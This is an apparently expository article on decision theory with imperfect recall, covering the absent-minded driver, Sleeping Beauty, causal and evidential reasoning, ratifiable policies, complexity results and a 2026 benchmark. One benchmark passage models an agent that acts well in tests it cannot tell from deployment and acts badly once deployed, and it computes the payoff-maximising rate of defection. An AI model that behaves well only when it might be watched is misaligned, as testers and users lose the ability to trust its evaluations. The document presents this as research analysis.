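EDT with double-halving also leads to p = 2/3. The trip ends in the disastrous area with probability 1 − p, at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p². All three histories pass through a crossing, so the driver doesn't change their probabilities when he finds himself at one. His expected payoff is then 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which is what he calculated at the bar. Schwarz (2008) offers this as the resolution of the puzzle in *The Absentminded Driver*, a draft subtitled "no paradox for halfers". It removes more of the puzzle than CDT with thirding does, because the driver still values the trip at 4/3 when he reaches a crossing, while a thirder's estimate rises to 8/5.

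EDT with thirding counts the trips home and to the motel twice, because each contains two crossings. After dividing by the expected number of crossings, 1 + p, the driver evaluates p as

[2 · 4p(1 − p) + 2p²]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

The slope is zero where 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.53. He thinks this policy is worth about 1.67, but at the bar he would have valued it at only 1.28. He exits too often because the worst of the three trips, the one on which he leaves at the first exit, gets only a single weight.

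According to Schwarz in *Lost memories and useless coins*, this result differs from Piccione and Rubinstein's 1/3 because they kept the belief fixed at 3/5, although an evidential agent should let it vary with p. He credits the corrected formula to Wlodek Rabinowicz. Lipman's 4/9 differs from both because his driver adjusts the belief only after comparing policies.

The remaining combination is CDT with double-halving. The trip that ends at the first exit has probability 1 − q, and half of the remaining probability q also goes to the first crossing, so the driver thinks he is there with probability 1 − q/2. Continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3q at the first crossing and loses him 3 at the second. His expected gain is

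(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − 3q/2 = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q².

At q = 2/3 this gain is 1/3, so he wants to continue more often than the best plan prescribes. The gain falls to zero at q ≈ 0.743, where the policy has an ex ante value of about 1.32. Under this combination he exits too rarely because halving gives the second crossing too little weight. At q = 2/3, he thinks he is half as likely to be at the second crossing as at the first, although he reaches it on two thirds of his trips.

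| Decision rule | Belief rule | Probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT | double-halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT | double-halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT | thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The figure of 0.743 depends on the assumption that a driver at the first crossing who tosses a coin with chance p of "continue" will continue with probability p. Some halfers reject this assumption. Schwarz points out that a halfer who updates on being at the first crossing in the ordinary way should give continuing a lower probability, p/(2 − p). For a fair coin this is 1/3, the same probability that a halfer Beauty gives tails when she learns that it is Monday and rules out Tuesday.

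The tipping point in Schwarz's formula is still 0.743, but randomising is no longer stable there. By the driver's estimate, continuing for certain and exiting for certain are each worth about 1.49, while continuing with probability 0.743 is worth only 1.32. Below the tipping point he prefers to continue for certain, and above it he prefers to exit for certain, so whatever he chooses, he has a reason to change his mind. Schwarz remarks in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* that on one interpretation the driver's problem remains unstable even if he may randomise.

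In a draft, Schwarz suggests a way for causal halfers to avoid the problem. The number q represents what the driver thinks he does at any crossing, including the one where he is now, so he can't hold it fixed while he varies p. Setting q equal to p gives 4p − 3p² again. But CDT then reaches 2/3 by letting the present choice determine q at every crossing, which Aumann and colleagues had objected to.

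*Lost memories and useless coins* claims that all four combinations lead to different solutions, although two of them recommend continuing with probability 2/3. A driver who combines EDT with double-halving strictly prefers 2/3 to every other probability, while a causal thirder who expects to continue with probability 2/3 is indifferent between all probabilities. This difference doesn't affect how well the driver does once he has settled on the policy, but it does affect whether his reasoning at a crossing could have led him to it.

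### Why the best policy passes the causal thirder's test

The driver's agreement with the plan made at the bar is an instance of a general theorem. Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent who uses generalised thirding. That is, no single deviation looks better to an agent who expects to follow the policy everywhere else. The proof uses only the product rule from calculus.

Let x be the probability that the policy assigns to action a at information set X. If the agent takes a at X twice on the path to some end point, that end point's term in the policy's value U contains x as a factor twice. The derivative of such a product with respect to x is a sum with one term for each occurrence of x, and each term is the product with that occurrence removed.

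Removing the occurrence at node h leaves the probability of reaching h, multiplied by the probability of going from there to the end point after taking a. Adding up all the end points gives

∂U/∂x = Σ P(h | π) · V(h, a),

where the sum runs over the nodes h in X, and V(h, a) is the expected payoff from taking a at h and following π afterwards, including on any later visit to X. The probabilities at X must add up to 1, so the agent can't raise x on its own. The derivative measures what a small amount of probability is worth if the agent gives it to a, before counting what the agent loses by taking it from another action.

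Suppose that π is ex ante optimal and uses a at X with positive probability, but that another action b at X has a higher derivative. Moving a small probability ε from a to b changes U by ε times the difference between the two derivatives, plus terms of order ε² and higher. If ε is small enough, the first term outweighs the rest and the change raises U, which contradicts the optimality of π. Every action that an optimal policy uses at X must therefore have the highest derivative there.

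The last step is to divide each derivative by Σ P(h′ | π), the expected number of visits to X. This number is the same for every action, so the division doesn't affect which action comes out highest. It turns the weights P(h | π) into the beliefs of generalised thirding and the derivative into

Σ P_GT(h | X) · V(h, a).

This is the expected utility of action a for a causal agent who changes only its present action. Every action that the optimal policy uses at X therefore maximises expected utility for a causal thirder. This proves the theorem for every information set that play reaches with positive probability.

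For the driver, the derivative for continuing is 1 · (4 − 3q) + q · 1 = 4 − 2q, and for exiting it is 1 · 0 + q · 4 = 4q. They are equal at q = 2/3, where both are 8/3. Dividing by the expected number of crossings, 5/3, gives the familiar 8/5. In the corridor with three identical doors, the derivative for leaving is 10c² and for continuing it is 20c − 17c². These are equal at c = 20/27, the best policy found earlier.

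A causal agent considers changing only one action at a time, but this is enough to detect whether a small change to all of them together would be an improvement. If the driver raises his probability of continuing from q to q + ε at both crossings, his ex ante value changes by (4 − 6q)ε − 3ε². The ε term is the sum of his gains from making the change at each crossing alone. The ε² term comes from making both changes on the same trip and is negligible when ε is small. Tewolde and colleagues describe the causal deviation as capturing the dominant effect of a small evidential one. When the changes are larger, the effect of combining them can matter, so a policy may pass the causal test without being ex ante optimal.

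Piccione and Rubinstein proved this result for their "modified multiself" approach. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later stated it in terms of CDT and generalised thirding, and Tewolde and colleagues give a similar proof. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the modified multiself approach to games with several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

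The argument also applies to memoryless environments, where a process may return to the same state many times. The weight of a state is then its expected number of visits. These numbers must be finite, or the beliefs would be undefined, so Cooper and colleagues assume that the process ends with probability 1 under any policy. The weights can include visits by simulated copies of the agent, so the theorem also applies to some problems with predictors.

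The theorem also refutes an objection in a footnote to Schwarz's draft. The objection is that Aumann and colleagues' method breaks down if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1, because no probability then satisfies their conditions. By the theorem, the ex ante optimum must satisfy them. The ex ante value is now 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2, and the causal driver's gain from continuing is proportional to 3 − 6q, which is zero at q = 1/2.

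Schwarz's complaint about a driver with a limited supply of coins is stronger. The best policy may require a probability that the agent can't produce, and the proof assumes that the agent can adjust its probabilities slightly. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CDT works badly for agents that can't randomise.

### Why the evidential double-halver agrees

The corresponding argument for EDT with double-halving needs no calculus. Suppose an agent at X considers a new distribution α over its actions, and takes its choice as evidence that it uses α on every visit to X but keeps to π at all other information sets. Let π′ be the policy with this change. The expected utility of α is

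Σ P(z | π′) · u(z) / P(X | π′),

where the sum runs over the histories that pass through X.

The agent's behaviour at X can't affect whether it reaches X at all, so P(X | π′) is the same for every α, and so is the contribution of histories that never reach X. Ranking the possible distributions at X by this formula is therefore the same as ranking the resulting policies by their ex ante value. If π is ex ante optimal, no α can do better.

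Double-halving also divides the probability of each history among the visits to X, but this doesn't change the result. If a history contains three visits, the agent gives each a third of the history's probability and expects the same final payoff u(z) at all three, so together they contribute as much as the undivided history would. Thirding instead counts the history three times, so an evidential agent gives too much weight to histories with many visits. A causal agent needs that extra weight because it considers the consequences of each visit separately.

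The evidential test is stricter than the causal one because it compares every distribution at X, not only small changes. If there is only one information set, as in the driver's problem, only ex ante optimal policies pass the evidential test. An evidential agent must also consider randomising explicitly. A causal agent can compare pure actions and ignore mixtures, since it never values a mixture more than the best action in that mixture. In the corridor, an evidential agent who compared only "always leave", worth 0, with "always continue", worth 1, would miss the mixture worth 1.83.

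If no path passes through an information set twice, thirding and double-halving give the same beliefs, because each path has at most one visit to count. An action at X also carries no evidence about other visits to X, because there are none. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the two equilibrium conditions coincide in such trees. Their proof assumes, as this version of EDT does, that an action is evidence only about other points in the same information set.

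### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they are certain to lose it money. Philosophers have used Dutch books to argue that particular belief rules are irrational, and Piccione and Rubinstein made an early argument of this sort against halving. Each time Beauty wakes, somebody offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. After tails, she gets the offer twice.

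A causal halfer considers only the bet at her current waking, values it at ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 1 = $0.05, and accepts. Since she accepts at every waking, she wins $1.10 after heads and loses $2 after tails, for an average loss of $0.45. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker can offer another bet on Sunday, in which she loses $1.50 on heads and wins $1.60 on tails. She values this bet at $0.05 too, so she takes it, and she loses $0.40 overall whichever way the coin lands.

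A causal thirder values the waking bet at −$0.30 and declines. An evidential halfer reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every waking, so she values the bet at ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 2 = −$0.45 and also declines. An evidential thirder declines this bet too, but she would accept one that loses $3 after heads and wins $1 at each waking after tails. On Sunday she would expect to lose $0.50 by accepting this second bet at every waking. Once awake, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win $2 in that case, so she values accepting at ⅓ · (−3) + ⅔ · 2 = $0.33. If she also takes a Sunday bet that pays $2.60 on heads and costs $2.50 on tails, she loses $0.40 overall after heads and $0.50 after tails.

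These results pair the rules in the same way as the driver's problem. Rachael Briggs argued in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that thirders can avoid such books by following CDT, and halfers by following EDT. Both pairings have been challenged.

Conitzer constructed a Dutch book against Beauties who follow EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders. It works because one choice can be evidence about another even if the agent makes them after different observations. A simplified version uses the earlier bet against the evidential thirder, but the researchers now wake Beauty in a white or a black room. After heads, she wakes once, and a second fair coin toss determines the colour of the room. After tails, she wakes once in each room, in random order.

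Suppose Beauty wakes in the white room. The history with heads and a white room has probability 1/4, and the histories with tails, which all include a white waking, have a total probability of 1/2. Both belief rules therefore give heads 1/3, because no history contains two white wakings. The colour doesn't affect the bet, so Beauty will presumably choose the same way in either room. If she treats her choice in one room as evidence of her choice in the other, she expects to win $2 after tails if she accepts, and she values accepting at $0.33, as the evidential thirder did. The same two bets now guarantee her a loss, even though she is a halfer.

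This doesn't contradict the theorem about EDT and double-halving, which assumes that her choice in the white room carries no evidence about the black room. Under that assumption, she would value the bet at ⅓ · (−3) + ⅔ · 1 = −$0.33 and decline. But someone who follows EDT can hardly ignore evidence just because taking it into account would lose her money. She could instead treat all wakings at which she reasons identically as one situation, whatever the colour of the walls. Heads then has a probability of 1/2 again, and she declines. This works here because the colour is irrelevant. If the right response depended on the colour, ignoring it would discard useful information, and she would have to compare whole policies to coordinate her responses to white and black.

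The causal thirder avoids this Dutch book because she also values the bet at −$0.33, but Theodore Korzukhin has constructed another one against thirders who follow CDT. A bettor can always decline every bet, so her best policy never loses on average, and by the theorem that policy is ratifiable for a causal thirder who can randomise. A Dutch book can therefore succeed against her only if she cannot randomise, has settled on a worse policy that is also ratifiable, or decides with mistaken expectations about her own behaviour.

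For example, suppose that Beauty wakes twice for certain and pays nothing if she declines both times, $1 if she accepts both times, and $2 if her answers differ. If she expects to accept at the other waking, accepting now means paying $1 and declining means paying $2, so she accepts and loses $1 for certain. A defender of CDT with thirding can reply that her beliefs about the day don't cause this loss, because accepting costs less than declining whichever day it is. But the defender must then concede that CDT with thirding doesn't always lead an agent to the best policy.

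### What good choices say about beliefs

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) examines whether 1/3 is the correct belief if causal thirders choose well and causal halfers do not. He finds the strongest support for this inference in what he calls additive games, where, roughly, Beauty's total payoff is the sum of what she earns at each waking. Her expected total is then the sum over wakings of the reach probability times the payoff at that waking. Thirding weights wakings by the same reach probabilities, so a causal agent who uses it always maximises her expected total. A causal halfer sometimes does not, as the bet with the $1.10 prize illustrates.

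Conitzer doesn't think this settles the matter. He warns that agents can choose badly for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, and the results above support his caution. In the $1.10 bet, the evidential halfer and the causal thirder make the same choice. The causal thirder's success supports a belief of 1/3 only if we already assume CDT, and someone who assumes EDT can use the same evidence to argue for 1/2. Matching the best policy therefore counts against combining CDT with halving or EDT with thirding, but on its own it doesn't favour either belief.

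The weights in the theorem also need not be the agent's beliefs. The proof produces the numbers P(h | π) and divides them by the expected number of visits only so that they add up to 1, which doesn't change which action is best. An agent could therefore use these weights to choose and still deny that they measure its confidence. Even the odds at which Beauty bets depend partly on what she cares about, so they don't directly measure her confidence either.

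If success in action can't decide between the rules, matching beliefs to known chances doesn't decide between them either. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis* considers a version in which the researchers toss a fair coin on each day that Beauty is awake, and Monday's toss decides whether they wake her on Tuesday. A halfer gives tails on Monday's toss a probability of 1/2, its known chance, but gives tails on "today's toss" only 3/8. A thirder gives tails on today's toss 1/2 but tails on Monday's toss 2/3. Each must therefore depart from the known chance under one of the two descriptions. Schwarz calls himself a halfer about degrees of belief and a thirder about how strongly evidence objectively supports a hypothesis. If that distinction is sound, halfers and thirders may partly be answering different questions.

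*The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness* (Spohn 2025) argues that the usual solution to the driver's problem rests on a common assumption about how beliefs involving "here" or "now" relate to beliefs that do not. Spohn formulates this assumption as a symmetry principle that holds prior to experience. Accepting such a principle gives someone a reason for their beliefs that doesn't depend on how good the driver's resulting choices are. A person who adopts thirding only because it makes CDT agree with the plan from the bar has no such reason, and is using the best policy to select the beliefs that are supposed to justify it.

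## Policies that are only locally best

The converse of the theorem about causal thirders is false, because a ratifiable policy need not be ex ante optimal and can even be the worst one available. The post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* therefore describes the causal thirder's test as a condition of local, not global, optimality.

### A driver who should never exit

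Suppose the driver now gets 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the end of the highway. If he continues with probability p at each crossing, his policy is worth

U(p) = (1 − p) · 1 + p(1 − p) · 0 + p² · 2 = 1 − p + 2p².

Always continuing earns 2, the highest payoff in the tree, and always exiting earns 1. The expected payoff is lowest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.875.

Now take a causal thirder at a crossing who expects to continue with probability q at the other one. If this is the first crossing, continuing is worth 2q and exiting is worth 1. If it is the second, which he reaches on a fraction q of his trips, continuing is worth 2 and exiting 0. His gain from continuing is therefore proportional to

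(2q − 1) + 2q = 4q − 1.

If he expects always to exit, q = 0 and the gain is negative. He is certain that he is at the first crossing and that, if he went on, he would leave at the second exit and get nothing. So he exits, as he expected. If he expects to continue with probability 1/4, the gain is zero and he has no reason to change, although every other policy is better.

The best plan requires the driver to continue twice on the same trip, and continuing only once is worse than not continuing at all. If a driver who always exits raises p from 0 to ε at both crossings, his ex ante value changes by −ε + 2ε². The loss of ε is what he would expect from considering each crossing separately, and the gain of 2ε² comes from the trips on which he continues twice. The loss exceeds the gain until ε passes 1/2, so no small change in his policy helps him. The original driver doesn't have this problem,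 because his curve 4p − 3p² bends downwards everywhere and its only level point is its maximum. The new curve bends upwards, so its level point is its minimum and it has a local maximum at each end.

A defender of CDT could dismiss p = 1/4 as unstable, since a driver who thought himself slightly more likely to continue at the other crossing would want to continue for certain. Always exiting is harder to dismiss, because the driver prefers to exit whenever he thinks his probability of continuing at the other crossing is below 1/4, so a little doubt about his own behaviour doesn't change his choice. An evidential double-halver avoids both bad policies, because he evaluates p by the same curve as the planner and picks p = 1.

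### Two observations

An evidential agent can also keep a worse plan when the better one requires changes at two different information sets. The agent with two switches, who forgets how it set the first, gets 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights and 0 for a mismatch. Suppose it plans to set both to the left. At the first switch, it expects to set the second to the left as planned, so it foresees a payoff of 0 if it chooses right. At the second switch, it reasons the same way about the first. No path passes through an information set twice, so EDT and CDT recommend the same actions, and the agent gets 1 instead of 2.

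In a comment on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, Caspar Oesterheld uses the same version of EDT, which revises the response to one observation at a time. An agent that took its choice at one switch as evidence about its choice at the other might avoid getting stuck on a policy that is only locally best, but it would give up the assumption that makes EDT agree with the best policy. Wei Dai's fix for updateless decision theory is to choose the responses to all observations together.

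A small game in the 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues distinguishes the causal test, the evidential test and ex ante optimality. The agent chooses among L, C and R at one information set, and L returns it to the same set. At another information set, it chooses between X and Y. The sequence L, R, X yields 5, the sequence R, Y yields 1, and every other sequence yields 0. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities of L, R, X and Y, a policy's expected payoff is 5lrx + ry.

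The best policy tosses a fair coin between L and R and then plays X, for an expected payoff of 5/4. The policy "R, then Y" has an expected payoff of 1 and passes the evidential test, because nothing beats R while Y is fixed, and X earns nothing while R is fixed. The policy "C, then X" has an expected payoff of 0 and passes only the causal test. A single deviation can't produce both an L and an R, so the causal agent sees no gain, but an evidential agent considers the coin toss and switches to it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in general, every ex ante optimal policy passes the evidential test and every policy that passes the evidential test passes the causal one, but neither converse holds.

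### One person as several players

These failures resemble those of a team whose members cannot talk to one another. Robert Strotz proposed in 1955 treating a person who decides at several moments as several selves. For a causal agent with imperfect recall, each decision point becomes a separate player, and all the players share one payoff. A ratifiable policy is then an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its action alone. For an evidential double-halver, each information set has one player, who controls every decision point in it. An equilibrium among players with a common payoff may be poor if they must change their actions together to reach a better one.

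Lambert and colleagues extend the "modified multiself" test to several players and call the result the multiselves agent equilibrium. They also adapt three standard concepts. Nash equilibrium requires that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Sequential equilibrium also requires sensible choices at information sets that play should never reach. Perfect equilibrium requires a strategy to remain a best reply when everybody makes occasional small mistakes. In the multiselves versions, every perfect equilibrium is sequential, every sequential equilibrium is Nash, and every Nash equilibrium is an agent equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium of each kind, and with perfect recall the three adapted concepts coincide with the standard ones.

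The stricter concepts don't rule out inferior policies for the driver with payoffs 1, 0 and 2. If he means always to exit but continues by mistake with a small probability ε, his gain from choosing to continue is proportional to 4ε − 1, which is still negative. Even the worst policy, p = 1/4, is a multiselves perfect equilibrium, because it already uses both actions and the possibility of mistakes gives him no new reason to change policy.

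The guarantee that an equilibrium exists can also come at a price. Lambert and colleagues describe an absent-minded driver on the run from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway. A camera ensures that he catches her at the second exit. If she continues with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

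Because this curve bends upwards in p, some pure policy is always better for her than any mixture. But the policeman can defeat any pure policy he foresees, so the game has no ordinary Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

The game does have a multiselves equilibrium, with p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45. The policeman is indifferent because p² = 1 − p, and the driver gains nothing from a single deviation because 2pq = 1 − q. She escapes 38 per cent of the time. Against the same policeman, she would escape 55 per cent of the time by always taking the first exit, and no policy gives her a lower chance of escape than the equilibrium one. Whether this counts as a solution depends on whether she controls only her present move. Lambert and colleagues think their concepts suit organisations whose members can't coordinate, but concede that in Rubinstein's "password game" their approach doesn't exclude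 an arguably unrealistic equilibrium.

In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass have players choose whole policies instead of individual actions. In their ex ante sequential equilibrium, players commit before the game starts to policies that must be optimal even at information sets that play is not expected to reach. A policy is compared only with alternatives that prescribe the same behavior at every node in an information set. In the tree where the agent sees a chance move, forgets it and then has to guess it, the agent can't compare its policy with guessing "left" after left and "right" after right, since no policy can do both. The driver with payoffs 1, 0 and 2 commits to continuing.

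This solution requires the agent to remember which policy it chose. Halpern and Pass give the example of a symmetric version of the guessing tree, where stopping pays 2, a correct guess 3 and a wrong guess −6. The agent can plan to stop after left, but go on after right and guess "right". Or it can plan to stop after right, but go on after left and guess "left". Both plans are worth 2.5. If the agent forgets its plan and tries to work it out again when guessing, it can't tell which of the two it was following. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop in both cases and settle for 2.

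### How hard the best policy is to find

An agent that wants to avoid bad equilibria has to search all policies for one that maximizes U. The probability distributions over the actions at one information set form a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. A policy picks one point from each simplex, and its ex ante value is a polynomial in the coordinates of these points.

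Conversely, any polynomial over such a domain can be turned into a decision problem. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. Chance first picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks 2x²y, the agent passes through information set x twice and y once. It gets 4, twice the coefficient, if it chooses "left" every time, and 0 otherwise. If chance picks the other term, the agent passes through x, y and z once each, and gets −6 if it chooses "left" every time, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff equals the polynomial. Planning without memory is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

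With perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that always solved it quickly could also quickly solve many problems that have no known fast method. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved an early result of this kind in 1992. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard for trees only three moves deep with a single information set, and also for trees without absentmindedness.

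Ratifiable policies are easier to find. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions identify candidates for a maximum under constraints. They hold at a point if no small permitted movement raises the value to first order. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the KKT points of U are exactly the policies that pass the causal thirder's test. A computer can therefore search for one by gradient descent, which here means taking small steps that increase U until the KKT conditions hold.

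*Imperfect-Recall Games* collects the results for a single agent. The evidential results in the table assume a fixed number of actions at each information set. PLS and CLS are classes of problems that repeated local improvement can solve, though no known method is always fast.

| Task | Extremely small error | Moderate error |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any policy reaches a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
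| Find a policy that passes the evidential test | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Find a policy that passes the causal test | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

These results give an agent with limited computing power a reason to settle for a ratifiable policy, but they don't guarantee that the policy is good. Finding the best ratifiable policy is also NP-hard, because the ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable and is therefore the best one.

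If U were concave, that is, if it curved downwards in every direction as the original driver's curve does, every ratifiable policy would be optimal. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) shows that even checking whether an imperfect-recall game has this property is computationally hard. Researchers can also restrict the kind of forgetting. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes, roughly, that players always know how many moves have been made, which rules out absentmindedness.

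*Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that deciding whether a game with several players has a Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. A multiselves equilibrium for causal agents, however, always exists, and finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games.

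### The 2026 benchmark

Worst-case results don't show how often local methods end up at bad policies. To find out, Tewolde and colleagues built a benchmark of 61 problems from three families. The largest problem has about 23 million nodes.

In simulation problems, a tester runs an agent in a simulation that it can't distinguish from real deployment, and deploys it only if it behaves well. In their simplest example, the agent gets 10 for acting badly once deployed, 1 for acting well, and 0 if the tester catches it. The tester runs at most two tests. If he decides before each one, with probability 4/5, whether to run it, an agent that acts well with probability g expects

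(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The best policy has g ≈ 0.55 and is worth about 2.43. Always acting badly is worth only 2, but it is ratifiable. The agent might pass the first test by acting well just once, but it expects to fail any second test, and it might already be in deployment, where acting well lowers its payoff by 9. It therefore stays at the worse policy for the same reason as the driver who always exits.

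In subgroup detection problems, the agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget the unsuitable ones for privacy. One version resembles Battleship played by someone who remembers hits but not misses. The third family consists of randomly generated trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees a global optimum if it finishes, with several local methods. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities in proportion to the derivatives, then moves the result back into the simplex. The user must choose the step size. AMSGrad is a variant that adapts its steps to past derivatives.

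For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture, as measured by the derivatives. It then plays the actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant, RM⁺, resets negative totals to zero after each step. Neither needs a step size. The derivatives equal the causal thirder's expected utilities up to a common factor, so each of these methods amounts to action-level reasoning repeated thousands of times.

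Each run stopped when it came within one millionth of satisfying the KKT conditions, reached 6,000 steps, or hit a time limit, usually four hours. For Gurobi, converging meant finding the global optimum. The results for the local methods are medians over runs from 12 random starting points.

| Method | Converged | Best value of any method, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
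| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi never finished on simulation problems with more than 100,000 nodes or on other problems with more than 20,000. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, it took over four minutes to find the optimum of 10.38, which RM⁺ reached in one second. On one with 4 million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes to reach the same value that RM⁺ reached in seven. Tewolde and colleagues say that regret matching often beats gradient descent by several orders of magnitude, but on problems with more than a million nodes that both methods finished, RM⁺ was less than ten times faster.

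AMSGrad converged most reliably, though the researchers chose the best of 27 settings for it on each problem. It sometimes converged to a worse policy. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, it finished in 23 minutes with a value of 15.87, while RM⁺ took over three hours and reached 16.36.

The local methods found the global optimum on every simulation and detection problem that Gurobi solved, but not on the random trees. On a tree with 7,000 nodes, Gurobi established an optimum of 0.53 in 25 minutes, while the local methods stopped within seconds at 0.49 or 0.50. On a tree with 35,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a policy with a value of 1.00, while RM⁺ stopped at 0.92. The local methods may therefore have done well on the simulation and detection problems because of those problems' structure, and nobody knows how close these methods came to the optimum on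 the largest ones.

Tewolde and colleagues also construct cases where all the local methods almost always fail. One of their functions, with suitable parameters, equals 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1, but decreases from x = 0 across nearly 98 per cent of the interval. A method that starts at random will nearly always go to 0 and stay there. Another function, 16x²(1 − x)², has its maximum of 1 at x = 1/2. Regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on 0 or 1, where the function is 0, and it stays there because the slope is also 0. Gradient descent succeeds if it starts close enough to the middle.

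### What forgetting costs, and when it pays

If the original driver could remember whether he had passed an exit, he would continue at the first crossing, leave at the second and get home every time, for a payoff of 4 instead of 4/3. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues generalise this comparison in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024). They define the value of recall as a player's payoff with full memory divided by the same player's payoff without it, which is 3 for the driver. For a class of games, it is the largest ratio that the class allows, or the limit if there is no largest.

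For a single agent that adopts the best policy, the ratio can't fall below 1 as long as payoffs are positive, because an agent with a memory can always ignore it. But the ratio has no upper limit. In a corridor of n identical doors where only leaving by the last one gives a payoff, an agent that can count always succeeds. An absentminded agent's best policy is to continue past each door with probability (n − 1)/n, which succeeds about 15 per cent of the time with three doors and 4 per cent with ten. With ten doors, recall multiplies the payoff by about 26, and this factor grows with the number of doors.

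The ratio also depends on how the agent chooses, so the definition refers to a particular solution concept. If the agent with two switches plans both settings in advance, it can choose two rights and earn 2 whether or not it will remember the first setting, so memory doesn't increase its payoff. An action-level agent without memory may be stuck at two lefts. With memory, it can work out that it would follow a right with another right, so it chooses right at the first switch and doubles its payoff.

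Memory can be harmful when other people respond to what an agent remembers. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* proves that in some two-player games, giving one player full recall reduces both players' equilibrium payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they were. This holds even if the original game has essentially only one equilibrium for causal agents, so the result does not depend on choosing a favourable equilibrium.

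Schlegel and Sun give an example, which they credit to Wei Dai, of a seller who would earn more by forgetting. The same customer visits a shop on two days and wants one item each day. The most he will pay is the same on both days, and the seller knows only that it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seller who remembers charges 0.3 on the first day. If the customer buys, she learns that he values the item highly and charges 0.6 on the second day; otherwise she charges 0.3 again. The customer foresees this, so he buys on the first day only if he values the item at 0.6 or more. The seller's average revenue is

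0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If she forgets the customer overnight, and he knows it, he has no reason to hold back. She charges 0.5 on both days and earns an average of 0.5 a day. Her forgetting takes the place of a binding promise not to exploit what she learns. The customer's average gain over the two days falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

In other cases both sides can benefit. A buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to buy it. Kenneth Arrow identified this obstacle to trade, and Schlegel and Sun show that it disappears if the buyer can commit to forgetting whatever he declines to buy. The buyers they have in mind are programs running in secure hardware, which can prove to outsiders that it has deleted the data.

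Agents may also need to forget together. In another of their examples, a gang extorts one business a day and kills owners who offer too little, because later victims will hear of it and pay more. If only one owner forgets this history, he gains nothing, since the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners forget together and the gang sees them do it, the gang no longer has any use for a reputation for violence and accepts low offers.

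*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) finds a weaker benefit for someone responding to a series of offers. With perfect recall, the responder immediately accepts the proposer's preferred terms. If the responder can't tell how many offers have already been made, there is also an equilibrium with randomised choices in which the responder has some bargaining power. But immediate acceptance of the proposer's terms remains an equilibrium, so absentmindedness doesn't guarantee a better deal.

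## How updateless choice works

The seller who forgets her customer overnight could earn just as much if she remembered him, provided he knew that she chose updatelessly. She would remember what he did on the first day but compare policies using the probabilities she held before he did it.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) described a procedure for updateless choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been discussing a "timeless decision theory" but had not published it, so Dai combined ideas from those discussions with some of his own.

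### The agent as a program

Dai puts the reader in the place of an artificial agent's decision program, S. Its input X is a string containing all the agent's memories and sense data, and its output Y is the decision. The program also has access to its own source code. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y rather than some other output Z for input X.

The most immediate consequence of choosing Y as S's output for input X is that every program that calls S with X receives Y. Anyone who knows how such a program works can trace what it does next. The choice also has consequences for programs that depend on S without calling it. One may compute the same function by a different method, another may agree with S only on some inputs, and a third may return just the first bit of S's output.

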